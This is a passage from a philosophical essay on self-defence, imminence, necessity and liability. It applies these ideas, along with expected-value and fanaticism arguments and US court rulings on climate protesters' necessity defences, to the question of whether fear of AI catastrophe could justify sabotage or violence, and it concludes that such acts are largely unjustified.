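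Christopher points out that defenders of the imminence requirement themselves often describe it in terms of proof. Ferzan says that the aggressor's act signals that the aggression has begun, and George Fletcher wants the attack to be visible to the community. Christopher compares this with the old rule that a woman who alleged rape had to show that she had resisted. Courts valued resistance as reliable evidence that she had not consented, but many jurisdictions abolished the rule because it put victims in danger. He thinks it is equally wrong to make someone wait for an attack so that a court can tell more easily who started it.

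He also doubts that timing can show who the aggressor is. Suppose an attack counts as imminent for the five seconds before it lands, and an attacker will fire at second ten. His attack is imminent from second five. The defender sees this and fires at second six, so the defender's shot was imminent from second one. By this measure, the defender was the first to pose an imminent threat and is therefore the aggressor.

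The puzzle is a good objection to Fletcher and his co-author Jens David Ohlin, who call imminence a nearly foolproof way of telling aggressors from defenders. It is a weaker objection to the ordinary legal rule, which requires the force a defender resists to be unlawful as well as imminent. The man who set out to commit murder is clearly the aggressor, regardless of timing.

### What still binds without imminence

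Larry Alexander, a law professor, goes as far as anyone in dropping the imminence requirement and is the most explicit about what he still requires. In *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*, Alexander (2013) holds that an attack need not be imminent if it is probable enough, and that the attacker need not have acted yet. In his example, Dinah is picnicking on a cliff when she notices that somebody has left a detonator wired to a balanced rock and that her enemy is walking in the valley below. She becomes liable to preventive force as soon as she decides to press the plunger, even if she has not moved.

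This sounds like the position Ferzan rejected in 2004, but Alexander writes that he and Ferzan now both believe that intending a culpable act makes a person liable to preventive force. In *Danger* (2011), they use similar reasoning to defend some restrictions on the liberty of dangerous people who have not yet committed a culpable act.

Alexander still requires the target to be a *culpable aggressor*, meaning someone who intends to impose a risk that would be unjustifiable on the facts as he himself believes them to be. Someone who sincerely thinks the risk is tiny may not qualify, however careless his reasoning, because Alexander does not regard negligence as culpable. The same may be true of someone who will become murderous only later. In Alexander's version of the jealous husband case, the husband is about to walk into his office, where he keeps a gun, and play a voicemail in which his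 wife confesses to an affair. If the husband is not yet culpable, Alexander says, neither the lover nor anyone else would be justified in attacking him now, although the lover might be excused.

Preventive force against someone who is not culpable is justified only if it is the lesser evil. Alexander imagines a soldier on his way to start a shift at a missile silo at 11:45. A dictator will order him to launch a nuclear missile at noon, and he will obey, but he doesn't know this yet. American special forces can stop him only before he goes in. Alexander thinks it is permissible for them to shoot him, because a nuclear attack would be much worse than killing him. In this example, an informant in the dictator's inner circle has supplied the time and place of the launch.

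The defender also needs strong evidence, including evidence about who the target is. Alexander describes a bystander who sees armed twins approaching a victim. The bystander thinks it equally likely that they are sisters who hate the victim or another pair who have been tricked into thinking the victim is a terrorist. Alexander says that a defender must be more than 50% confident that he faces a culpable attacker. He does not know how much more, and he complains that almost nobody who writes about self-defence has tried to say. Alexander (2018) returns to the question in *The Need to Attend to Probabilities* for people defending others, who cannot excuse a mistake by pleading fear for their own safety.

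Schroeder's case also illustrates the remaining conditions. He had to show that he had no other means of protecting himself, and he had not asked for help. His attack also had to be effective. If Riggs had already sold the debt to other prisoners, as he had threatened to do, they could have collected it by force, and injuring Riggs would not have prevented that. The force also had to be proportionate, so Schroeder could not have used deadly force to avoid a slap.

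Alexander wonders whether a plainly culpable attacker deserves the protection of necessity and proportionality at all. He asks why a woman should endure a slap to spare the life of the man slapping her. He tentatively answers that she can never be certain her attacker is culpable, which may be reason enough to keep both limits in every case. If so, the limits are especially important when the defender is very unsure of the attacker's culpability.

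Time still matters on this view, because it affects whether these conditions hold. Alexander notes that a longer wait gives the attacker more chances to abandon his plan or become unable to carry it out. Allhoff adds that it gives everyone else more opportunities to intervene. He imagines a terrorist training camp that will disband tomorrow, but that a drone could destroy tonight. If it disbands, its trainees will slip into American society and begin killing people in about ten years. Allhoff thinks the strike could be justified, but only after ruling out the possibility that the trainees lose their resolve, the political conflict ends, or diplomacy or the police stop them. Any of these could easily happen over ten years, and a real forecast does not guarantee that they won't.

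### Mistakes and pretexts

The main objection is that if people may attack before a threat is imminent, more of them will attack the wrong person, or attack for bad reasons and call it defence. Joshua Dressler, a criminal law scholar whose argument Christopher sets out, accepts that the imminence rule is meant to ensure that force is necessary, but thinks it does this better than a direct test of necessity. In his view, predictions about what someone will do in the distant future are too speculative, whereas once an attack is under way or about to begin, the chance of a mistake is close to nil.

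Christopher replies that if the aim were only to avoid mistakes, the law should make victims wait until the attack has started. Nobody wants that, because many victims would then be helpless. But the imminence rule also leaves some victims helpless, so he does not see how its defenders can justify drawing the line where they do. I think this reply does not show that the line is arbitrary, because a rule that has to balance two kinds of error will sometimes produce both.

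Others answer that courts can deal with weak claims one at a time. The majority in *Norman* worried about acquittals resting on a wife's predictions of what her husband would have done. Justice Martin of the Supreme Court of North Carolina replied that invented evidence is a risk in every self-defence case, that the dead man is often the only other witness, and that several people had confirmed Judy Norman's account. That is a fair answer about trials, but a trial takes place after the killing. Someone deciding whether to attack has no jury to consult, and if he has persuaded himself that nothing else will work, he will find it hard to notice that he is wrong.

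Governments' justifications for killings provide some evidence about pretexts. After an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassim Soleimani in January 2020, President Trump told reporters that Soleimani had been plotting imminent attacks. Days later, the formal American letter to the United Nations relied on a series of earlier Iranian attacks instead. *Through the Looking Glass*, an article by the US Army lawyer Oakley, concludes that states should have to show necessity, with imminence as only one relevant factor. Allhoff similarly complains that the Obama administration emptied "imminent" of meaning when it justified killing a suspected terrorist partly by the "relevant window of opportunity", and he would prefer officials to admit that they are talking about necessity. But officials who can stretch a fairly concrete word like "imminent" would find "necessary" even easier to stretch.

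Allhoff concedes that the best argument for the imminence requirement is practical, because the requirement serves as a "stopgap" against people who claim necessity too quickly. He still objects that it is unfair to the rare person who had no choice. Legislators could accept that unfairness for the sake of a clear rule and leave judges to reduce the sentence, but someone who did only what she had to do would still have a conviction.

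### Where the two views agree

Both sides would let the captive act at the third breakfast, and both would convict Ha and the first of Fletcher's loan-shark killers. Both allow defensive force only against the person who poses the threat, and neither accepts fear in place of evidence about that person. Steinhoff's conditions for using force to prevent a planned murder are also close to the ones Alexander and Allhoff keep.

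So neither view justifies violence by someone who has months or years to act, can still appeal to the police, the courts or a legislature, and is relying on a forecast of what other people will do. The two sides disagree about someone in Albert's position, who has proof that an attack is coming, nobody to turn to and a single chance to prevent it. Allhoff, who has more reason than most to look for such a case, says that there are none in practice.

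## The view that a small chance of great harm can justify acting early

Most of the cases that divide Ferzan from Allhoff have a single victim, so someone who fears human extinction may think they have little bearing on his position. Even if a 30% chance that one man will be attacked is too low to justify force, a 1% chance that eight billion people will die amounts to eighty million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). If he can make that loss even slightly less likely, he may conclude that he should accept almost any present sacrifice to do so, long before the danger is imminent.

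### Multiplying probability by magnitude

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this reasoning its standard form in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defines an *existential risk* as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth early, or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when the person lives or whether they exist yet.

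On these assumptions, extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because killing everyone also prevents all the history that might have followed.

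Bostrom then estimates how much history that is. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, a change of 10^-8, is then worth 10^8 lives, or a hundred million. If future minds run on computers, he puts the figure at 10^52 lives or more. Even with only a 1% chance that this figure is right, he says, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His figures actually multiply out to ten billion times more than that.)

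He thinks shaky probabilities do little to weaken the argument. If you cannot tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it is empty. A reassuring calculation may also be wrong. Suppose scientists put the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious error, and in those cases the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

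Bostrom uses the argument to choose among good causes. People who use it to justify drastic action, whether non-violent law-breaking or violence, also have to weigh harm to other people and assume that the act makes the catastrophe less likely. They have probably thought much harder about the size of the catastrophe than about that assumption.

### A dam with a one-in-ten chance of failing

Suppose a dam has a 10% chance of failing this year, and failure would kill 1,000 people downstream, which is 100 deaths in expectation. A man who lives nearby believes damaging the gates today would relieve the pressure. The water would ruin a farm, but the chance of failure would fall to 9%, saving ten lives in expectation. If those figures were certain, many people would think ruining the farm was justified.

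But he may be wrong about how the dam works. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the damage weakens the structure and raises the risk to 11%, and a 40% chance that it lowers the risk to 9% as he hopes. Expected deaths are then 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = 102, so he has ruined the farm and added two expected deaths. His act also endangers a thousand people, so it no longer counts as non-violent law-breaking, whatever he intended.

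More generally, let N be the number of people the disaster would kill and p the probability that the act helps. If it helps, it lowers the risk by a; if it backfires, it raises the risk by b. The number of lives it saves in expectation is

N × [p × a − (1 − p) × b].

N multiplies everything in the brackets, so a bigger disaster makes the result larger but cannot turn a harmful act into a helpful one. With eight billion people below the dam instead of a thousand, the same act would cause sixteen million expected deaths. When a and b are equal, the act reduces expected deaths only if it is more likely to help than to backfire. If a failed attempt would add three percentage points of risk and a successful one would remove only one, the act has to be more than 75% likely to help, even before counting the harm to the farm.

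The man may have excellent evidence from engineers' reports on the cracks that the dam is dangerous, but almost none about what damaging the gates would do. Someone who has spent years studying how AI might cause a catastrophe is in a similar position if he has never studied how companies, governments and the public react to trespass, sabotage or violence.

### What makes a harmful option necessary

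So far the man has compared damaging the gates only with doing nothing. The necessity condition requires him to compare it with all his other options, including milder ones that may fail. A rule that forbids killing whenever something milder *might* work would require a victim to try to disarm his attacker even if that gave him a 0.1 chance of survival and shooting her gave him 0.9. But if the rule let him choose whatever gave him the best chance, however harmful, he could kill her even if disarming her gave him 0.85.

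Seth Lazar, in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, considers several thresholds between these extremes and finds the same kind of counterexample near each one. He concludes that a harmful option is necessary if and only if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that, compared with every less harmful alternative, the extra harm it risks is justified by the extra protection it gives the victims.

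In symbols, let HI be the harm an option inflicts and HA the harm it averts, both measured as risks and weighted by moral importance. Option 1, the more harmful one, is necessary given option 2 only if

HI₁ − HI₂ ≤ HA₁ − HA₂.

Lazar illustrates this with numbers. If one option inflicts 10 units of harm to avert 10, and another inflicts 11 to avert 10, the second fails because its extra unit of harm averts nothing. An option that inflicts 15 to avert 14 also fails, because it inflicts five more units than the first option and averts only four more. If the alternative is to do nothing, HI₂ and HA₂ are both zero and the test becomes HI₁ ≤ HA₁, which is the proportionality requirement.

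The man by the dam could also take his worries to the engineers who run it. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that they will listen and make repairs that cut the risk of failure from 10% to 4%. Talking to them then saves six lives in expectation and harms no one. Suppose too that they will not listen to someone who has just wrecked their gates. If damaging the gates has a 75% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point and a 25% chance of raising it by one, it saves five lives in expectation. Damaging the gates therefore does less expected good and more harm than talking to the engineers, even though talking will probably fail.

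The formula alone does not defeat the expected-harm argument. If a drastic act would cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point more than any lawful option, the right-hand side of the inequality is 800,000 lives, counting only people now alive. Very little on the left could outweigh that. So for anyone who accepts these magnitudes, much depends on how they know the drastic act would do better and how much weight they give to the people it harms.

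Lazar asks what a *reasonable* person would judge given the evidence, so the defender's own confidence does not settle the matter. The weight given to a harm depends on whether the person harmed is responsible for the threat or a bystander. A defender who is unsure which of these he is harming, or whether there is an unjustified threat at all, has to give more weight to the harm he does and less to the harm he averts.

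Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an injury counts as 5 units if the injured person is responsible for a real threat and as 50 if she is not. A defender who is 95% sure she is responsible should count it as about 7, and one who is only 10% sure should count it as about 45.

Lazar applies this reasoning to soldiers, who usually cannot tell whether the enemy's cause is unjustified or which enemy soldiers bear much responsibility for it. Killing any one of them also does little to avert the larger threat. He says that in an extreme case such doubts might rule out force, leaving the defender with surrender or non-violent means, even if these would very probably fail. He thinks this standard would condemn most of the killing in wars that people regard as just, so he accepts a looser one for war, but not for individuals. A private person who attacked people to prevent an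 AI catastrophe would have most of a soldier's uncertainties but would still be held to the stricter standard.

The comparison may also have to include what other people could do. *Necessity and Other-Defence*, a philosophy paper, imagines that X can stop an attack only by inflicting at least five units of harm, while Y can stop it by inflicting three. It argues that X may not act if Y is able and willing to, because defensive force is meant to avert the threat, not to punish the attacker. If X cannot know whether Y will help, he may still be permitted to act on the evidence he has. Likewise, a protester who knows that a regulator is about to step in has a weaker case for acting than one who has good reason to expect the regulator to do nothing.

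Some philosophers widen the comparison further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two runaway trolleys, each about to kill five people, with time to divert only one. Diverting the first will kill a workman, while diverting the second will kill nobody. It seems wrong to divert the first, even though that is the only way to save the five people in front of it, because diverting the second saves as many people without killing anyone. Anyone who relies on expected lives should find this persuasive, since they count every expected life equally. Their alternatives then include every lawful way of reducing the risk by as much, and every other way of saving as many people, not just other ways of stopping one company or project.

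### Who is responsible for a risk that thousands of people create

How much weight a harm carries depends heavily on whether the person who suffers it is liable to it. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, holds that people are liable if their objectively unjustified action makes them morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. A careful driver who loses control of her car meets this test.

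McMahan compares the driver with a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb. If the man makes a call, he will kill somebody, but he is not liable, because phoning people is not the kind of activity that endangers them and he had no reason to suspect that this call would. AI developers who know of warnings about catastrophic risk are more like the driver than the man with the phone. If their work were about to kill people, McMahan's account would make it hard for them to deny all responsibility.

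But the driver is liable because her car *is* out of control. On a day when she arrives safely, she has threatened nobody, and a pedestrian who blew up her car because one drive in many millions ends badly would be killing an innocent woman. On this account, if a company's work has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that its developers are not liable for one. An attacker who doubts the forecast must therefore also doubt whether his victims have done anything to lose their protection. Under Alexander's test of culpability, a developer might be liable even if nothing went wrong, but the attacker would have to know what she believed about the risk.

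McMahan also holds that people are not liable to attack for acting justifiably. For example, a bomber pilot in a just war whose raid will unavoidably kill a proportionate number of civilians is not liable to be killed. McMahan thinks the civilians may still shoot him down to save their lives, but third parties may not do so on their behalf. If a developer's work turned out to be justified, perhaps because it made dangerous systems safer, an outsider could not claim to be defending others against her.

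Many people who work on AI think their work is harmless or makes the technology safer, and some may be reasonably mistaken. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, counts people who reasonably but wrongly believe that a risky activity will cause no wrongful harm among *minimally responsible threateners*, who bear some responsibility for a threat without being culpable. For McMahan, liability comes in degrees, so such people are liable to less harm than culpable threateners. He thinks the pedestrian might have to accept a minor injury to spare the careful driver's life.

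Responsibility is harder still to assign when thousands of people each contribute a little. McMahan says that people can be liable for contributing to a wrong that someone else carries out. An official who writes dishonest legal arguments that make torture possible is liable to some harm if it would save a prisoner from the torturer. The torturer's mother is not liable, although he would not exist without her, because having a child does not cause the child's later decisions in the right way. McMahan does not try to define the right way exactly.

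The philosopher Helen Frowe argues that even tiny contributions can make people liable. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Bathtub, a murderer holds his victim down in an empty bath and offers $20 to anyone who helps fill it. A hundred and ten people each pour in a litre of water, and a hundred litres are enough to drown the victim, so no single litre makes any difference. Yet it seems that the victim may kill at least one of the helpers if that is the only way to escape.

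Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, describe this dispute as it applies to civilians who support an unjust war by voting for it, making weapons or writing propaganda. Frowe accepts that many of them have lost their right not to be killed, but are protected by the difficulty of identifying them and of attacking them without harming the innocent. McMahan, Lazar and Cécile Fabre think most civilians contribute too little, or too remotely, to be liable to attack. Fabre requires each person's own contribution to pass a threshold of significance.

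Beebee and Kaiserman point out that nobody had said how to measure a cause's contribution to an outcome, and they propose a way. They divide the probability of the outcome given that cause by the sum of the same probabilities for all the causes that jointly produced it. For example, if a drunk driver's crash in the rain had a probability of 0.9 given his drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, his drunkenness contributed 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 82%, and the rain about 18%. In a violent storm, mild drunkenness might have contributed almost nothing.

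How much a person contributes therefore depends on circumstances that she cannot control and that often nobody knows. Driving ammunition to the front might contribute a lot to one battle and very little to another. Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that degrees of contribution do not give neat moral lines between kinds of people or kinds of work. An outsider cannot tell from the job titles on an AI company's staff list who is liable, and the list will include people who do payroll or try to make the systems safer.

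Even on Frowe's view, an AI company's employees are unlike the people around the bath. Each helper there knows that he is helping a murderer, the victim is certain to drown, and killing a helper lets her escape. The employees are not joining in an attack on anyone, and the harm is a forecast. The work would also almost certainly go on without any one of them, like the weapons factory in Beebee and Kaiserman's example, which runs just as well with 99 workers as with 100. Hurting someone who makes no difference prevents nothing, so it cannot be necessary, even if she is liable to be harmed.

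A critic might reply that employees share responsibility because they belong to a common project. Bazargan has defended a similar view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a bank robbery in which the gang's lookout falls asleep and contributes nothing. He still seems a legitimate target if shooting him would make the others run away and so save a witness. But the lookout agreed to take part in an armed robbery, whereas someone who agrees to write software has not agreed to take part in killing anyone, even if the software later proves dangerous.

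Bystanders, such as a company's neighbours and visitors or drivers stuck behind a blockade, have an even stronger claim not to be harmed. An activist who harms them has to justify it as the lesser evil. The usual example of this justification is diverting a runaway trolley that will kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. The person at the switch knows that diverting the trolley will save the five. Now suppose that killing a bystander would have a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million people. The expected benefit is ten lives, twice that of the trolley case, but there is a 999,999 in a million chance that the killing saves no one. Many people who would divert the trolley would refuse to kill the bystander, and the larger expected benefit does not by itself explain why they should change their minds.

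Lazar allows that harming a person who is not liable can sometimes be the lesser evil if the harm is very slight and the harm it prevents is very serious. This leaves some room for non-violent law-breaking that delays strangers for an hour, if there is good evidence that it helps, but almost none for violence.

### Damage to property as defence of others

Property damage is the hardest case to classify, and climate ethics has a careful argument in its favour. *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?* (Arridge, 2023) argues that destroying the property of large polluters can be defence of others. On this argument, some companies contribute enormously to climate change, although they have long known that this is extremely harmful and could have avoided it. They are therefore culpable aggressors, liable to harm that is proportionate and effective, and destroying their equipment can meet both conditions.

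Arridge applies the argument to companies, treating them as agents that make their own decisions and citing an estimate that a hundred of them account for 71% of greenhouse gas emissions in recent decades. Arridge leaves open whether the argument extends to individuals. Focusing on companies avoids much of the difficulty about small contributions, since the company bears the loss. But Arridge concludes only that there is one good reason for the act, which may be outweighed by the danger to bystanders, the chance that the public turns against the cause, and higher oil prices that would hurt the poor most.

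Arridge also drops the necessity condition and requires only that the damage be effective. His example is an attacker who could be stopped with a hard blow or by tickling his cheek with a feather. It would be unfair to condemn a victim who didn't know tickling would work for choosing the blow. But the example gives no reason to drop the necessity condition, which covers only options the victim has reason to know about. Arridge says that peaceful protest may be less harmful than sabotage but also less likely to succeed. On Lazar's test, anyone defending sabotage would still have to show that the difference in likely success is big enough to justify the damage.

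The argument is much weaker for AI. Emissions already cause harm that scientists can measure. Destroying a device that emits carbon dioxide stops its emissions, though Arridge admits that the overall effect of sabotage is an open empirical question. An AI catastrophe is a forecast that many developers sincerely reject, so it is hard to call them culpable aggressors. Destroying a piece of AI equipment also has no comparably direct link to a lower probability of extinction.

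Arridge's claim that sabotage can be proportionate rests partly on the number of people at risk. He asks what a pipeline is worth when the wellbeing of "countless future generations" is at stake. With stakes that high, any amount of property damage will count as proportionate, and so will many other acts.

### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it ranks even a tiny chance of a large enough benefit above any certain benefit, however great. Maximising expected value is fanatical when there is no upper limit on value. In a story known as Pascal's mugging, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks his victim for the wallet anyway and promises to come back tomorrow with a fortune. The victim thinks this almost impossible, so the mugger raises his offer until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

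If the rule applied to law-breaking, people with opposite beliefs could both use it to justify their crimes. One person might think that a laboratory's work will end the human race, while another thinks that delaying the work will, because only advanced AI could stop the next engineered plague. Both can count 10^16 future lives in favor of acting and conclude that they are justified in harming the people who stand in their way.

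People worried about AI often answer that the probabilities they have in mind are not tiny, and it is true that people sensibly buy insurance and repair dams against a 10% chance of disaster. But an individual's decision depends on how much his own act changes that probability. A single trespass or smashed machine might, with luck, lower a 10% risk to 9.999999%, which is Bostrom's reduction of one millionth of a percentage point.

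The same act could also raise the risk by the same amount. Suppose the activist thinks the act is 50.1% likely to help and 49.9% likely to backfire. With 10^16 lives at stake, the formula from the dam example gives an expected gain of 200,000 lives. If he changes his guess by 0.2 percentage points, to 49.9% likely to help and 50.1% likely to backfire, the formula gives an expected loss of 200,000 lives and he loses his justification.

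One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But the threshold is difficult to set, and ignoring small risks can have bad results. For example, a factory that exposes each of eight billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death will kill about 8,000 of them, even though each person could dismiss the risk as negligible.

Another way out is to say that value has a ceiling, so that very large numbers of lives add less and less. Defenders of fanaticism, such as Hayden Wilkinson, reply to both proposals with a series of trades. A 99% chance of saving a million people seems better than the certainty of saving a thousand, and a 98% chance of saving a billion seems better still. Each further step multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number saved by a thousand. After a thousand steps the chance is about one in 23,000, and with enough steps it becomes as small as you like. Anyone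 who would rather save the original thousand has to refuse one of these trades, though it looks just like the trade before it, or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next.

Fanaticism is a real puzzle, and nobody has a solution that most philosophers accept. But the trades used to argue for it assume that the probabilities are known and that the gamble can only help. An activist has to estimate the effect of his own act, which could also make things worse, so he could accept fanaticism in principle and still have no reason to break the law.

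The size of the stakes is also open to dispute. A model on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog implies that cutting extinction risk by a given fraction is worth less when the risk is higher, because people who survive this century are then unlikely to survive many more. The model assumes that the risk of extinction in each century, r, never changes, and that each century humanity survives is better than the last by a fixed amount. If v is the value of a single century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v ÷ r. If r is 20%, even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only five times the value of one century.

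A pessimist can keep Bostrom's enormous numbers only by believing that the risk will later fall almost to nothing and stay there. Some do believe this, because they think a civilisation that gets through the next century or two will have learned to protect itself. The case for drastic action now then depends on that forecast too. The argument can leave out the distant future, since the deaths of everyone now alive would be terrible enough, but tiny reductions in risk then look much less valuable.

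### Why many who accept the arithmetic reject harmful rule-breaking

Bostrom concludes from his calculation that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he calls this a rule of thumb and "not a principle of absolute validity", since there are other moral ends. He means it to help people decide where to direct their altruism. He suggests funding research on the risks and building humanity's ability to respond to them, including by mobilising a strong, coordinated global response.

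That last suggestion gives his readers a reason to avoid violence that follows from their own reasoning. If the world can prevent catastrophe only by cooperating, violence increases the risk when it makes governments, companies and researchers less willing to trust the people raising the alarm. Anyone who multiplies the benefits of violence by 10^16 has to multiply this harm by 10^16 as well.

*Longtermists*, who think improving the far future is a central moral priority, have made similar points. In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill writes that calculations that seem to justify a harmful act by its good consequences are almost never right in practice. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord tells readers who want to reduce the risk of extinction not to act unilaterally or without integrity, partly because one unscrupulous person could discredit everyone else working on the problem.

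Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have an older argument for keeping to ordinary moral rules. R. M. Hare thought people should calculate carefully when deciding which habits and principles to have, and then mostly stick to them. In a crisis, people lack information and time, and they tend to favour the answer they already wanted. Following a rule against hurting people has better results over a lifetime than making a fresh calculation each time.

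Suppose that a hundred people each become convinced that a harmful act is necessary to prevent a disaster, and that five of them are right. Each correct act saves ten lives, and each mistaken one kills two people. If all hundred act, they save 50 lives and cause 190 deaths. Since all of them feel equally sure, anyone without evidence that the others lack should assume that he is probably among the 95 who are wrong. The problem is worse when any one person can act alone, because the person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits, an effect known as the *unilateralist's curse*.

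Uncertainty about which moral theory is correct is another reason for restraint. Someone who finds consequentialism convincing may still think there is a fair chance that people have rights that no amount of good can override. He can avoid a possible grave wrong by choosing lawful means, usually with little harm to his cause. Fanaticism is a problem here too, since a theory that puts 10^16 lives at stake might outweigh every other theory he gives any credence to. MacAskill and others have looked for ways to prevent one theory from dominating simply because its numbers are bigger.

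A believer in absolute rights will find all this too weak, because it condemns harming innocent people only when doing so would have worse expected consequences than an alternative. A consequentialist has to admit that the man by the dam should ruin the farm if he knows for certain that this will save ten lives and he has no better way to save them. Most other moral theories would probably let him do that too, provided he compensated the farmer. They disagree with the consequentialist about a version in which the farmer would drown.

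## Courts that refused climate protesters the necessity defence

Suppose the man by the dam is on trial for ruining the farm and says he chose the lesser evil. The judge will want to know whether he had a lawful way to get the dam repaired, how soon it was going to fail, and whether damaging the gates would have saved anyone. Climate protesters in several countries have faced the same questions. Scientists can measure the danger they feared, and most of the protesters did nothing worse than block a road, a railway or an office. Even so, judges rarely let people who commit civil disobedience argue necessity, according to the Canadian news site The Tyee (2024). It also reported that activists who are allowed to argue it often escape conviction, so much depends on whether the judge allows the defence.

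### A ban on the defence for indirect protest

The strictest American ruling arose from a protest about El Salvador rather than climate change. On 4 December 1989, thirty people entered an Internal Revenue Service office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest against American involvement there. They chanted, splashed fake blood on the counters, walls and carpet, and ignored a federal officer's orders to leave. Three of them, Gregory Schoon, Raymond Kennon and Patricia Manning, later argued that they had acted to prevent more bloodshed in El Salvador. The trial judge accepted that their motives were purely humanitarian but refused to consider the necessity defence.

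They appealed to the federal court that covers nine western states. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the judges listed four things that a defendant must have some evidence of before he can use the defence:

- he faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser one;
- he acted to prevent imminent harm;
- he reasonably expected his conduct to avert that harm directly;
- he had no legal alternative.

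The trial judge had found that the Tucson protesters failed on imminence, on the effect of their protest and on legal alternatives. The appeals court went further than it needed to and ruled out the defence for everyone who commits *indirect* civil disobedience, which means breaking one law to protest against a different law or a policy. The Tucson protest was indirect because the protesters had no objection to the law against obstructing a tax office. Black Americans who sat at segregated lunch counters were committing *direct* civil disobedience, because they broke the rule they objected to. The judges also counted it as direct to physically stop a policy from causing a specific harm. In their example, protesters block the delivery of a suspected carcinogen that a city council has ordered put into the drinking water.

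The court explained the ban by saying that the defence allows exceptions to the law that legislators would have made themselves had they considered the situation. A prisoner may escape from a burning jail, a hiker lost in the woods may take food from a cabin, and a crew may mutiny if they think their ship is unseaworthy. This reasoning doesn't help people who oppose a government policy, because legislators have already considered the situation and chosen the policy.

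The judges concluded from this that a lawful policy cannot in itself count as a harm, and that any wider harm it causes is too general for a criminal court to weigh. They also found no direct link between the protest and its aim. Someone who demolishes a house to make a firebreak stops the fire himself, but a protest with fake blood in Tucson could reduce the killing in El Salvador only if Congress changed its mind. Because Congress can always change its mind, the judges held that lobbying it is always a legal alternative, however unlikely to work.

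The judges in *Schoon* deliberately did not rely on imminence, because they thought some indirect protests might concern a harm that really was imminent. Under their ruling, a protester who broke an unrelated law to change a policy would be refused the necessity defence even if he could prove the disaster was due next week.

The argument about legal alternatives is the weakest part of the opinion. The judges said nobody would expect a prisoner in a burning jail to wait in his cell in case someone came to save him. Lobbying may be just as hopeless, and they gave no good reason for treating it differently. Seth Lazar's version of the necessity condition, discussed above, would compare how likely each option is to work. But that comparison would not obviously favour the protesters, because their own plan also depended on Congress changing its mind.

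Judge Fernandez agreed that the three defendants should lose, but he did not join the majority in ruling out the defence for all such cases, because he thought the court's earlier decisions prevented it from doing so. He also doubted that the defence rested entirely on social benefit, asking what benefit there is in letting a condemned mass murderer escape from a burning prison. Still, he expected the defence to fail in nearly every future case of this kind.

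### A lawsuit that was already under way

Unlike the Tucson protesters, Tim DeChristopher interfered directly with what he was protesting against. In December 2008 the federal Bureau of Land Management held an auction in Salt Lake City for oil and gas leases on 131 parcels of land in Utah. DeChristopher, a student, came to join the demonstration outside, decided it would not achieve much and went in. He told an official he was a bidder and signed a form certifying his bids would be in good faith. He bid up the prices of more than ten parcels, then won fourteen for almost $1.8 million, which he did not have. Officials suspended the auction. A jury convicted him of interfering with the leasing process and of making a false statement, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

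Before the trial, the prosecution had asked the judge to exclude the necessity defence. DeChristopher submitted extensive evidence about global warming and about environmental laws that he said the Bureau had broken, but the judge ruled it insufficient. The Tenth Circuit agreed in *United States v. DeChristopher* (2012), without considering whether the harm was imminent or whether his bids had helped prevent it. It held that he had a legal alternative, which was to file or join a lawsuit. Two days before the auction, environmental groups had asked a federal court to block the leases on 77 of the parcels, which it did the following month. DeChristopher objected that a statute required the Bureau to issue the leases within 60 days of full payment. The judges answered that a court could stop it from doing so, as one had. All three judges rejected his necessity claim, although one would have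 overturned his conviction for interfering with the leasing process.

The judges' use of the legal-alternative requirement against DeChristopher is convincing, because the lawsuit concerned many of the same leases and succeeded. But the judges had the benefit of hindsight. Nobody in the auction room knew that the groups would win, and formal objections to all 131 parcels had not stopped the sale. Even judged by what he could have known that day, his defence probably still fails, because a lawsuit already before a judge is a much better prospect than a letter to Congress.

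### Evidence that the jury had to ignore

In September 2014, five climate activists blocked a railway line north of Seattle to protest against crude oil trains. The press called them the Delta 5. At their trial in January 2016, Judge Anthony Howard of Snohomish County first refused to let them argue necessity, then changed his mind. According to their supporters, this was the first time an American court had heard the defence in a climate case. The Stranger (2016), a Seattle newspaper, reported that the jury heard three days of testimony from experts on climate, energy policy and hazardous cargo, and from a doctor and a railway whistleblower.

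Howard then ruled that the jury could not consider the defence because the defendants had not shown that they lacked a reasonable legal alternative. He told the jurors to disregard all the expert evidence. The defendants' lawyers pointed to testimony about the influence of the railway and oil industries on federal regulators. Patrick Mazza, who represented himself, argued that lawful means would not work unless direct action first gave the system "some kind of shock". This implies that lawful means would work after such a shock, which makes the blockade a way to make legal politics more effective. That is a respectable theory of protest, but it is hard to fit into a defence that requires having no reasonable legal alternative.

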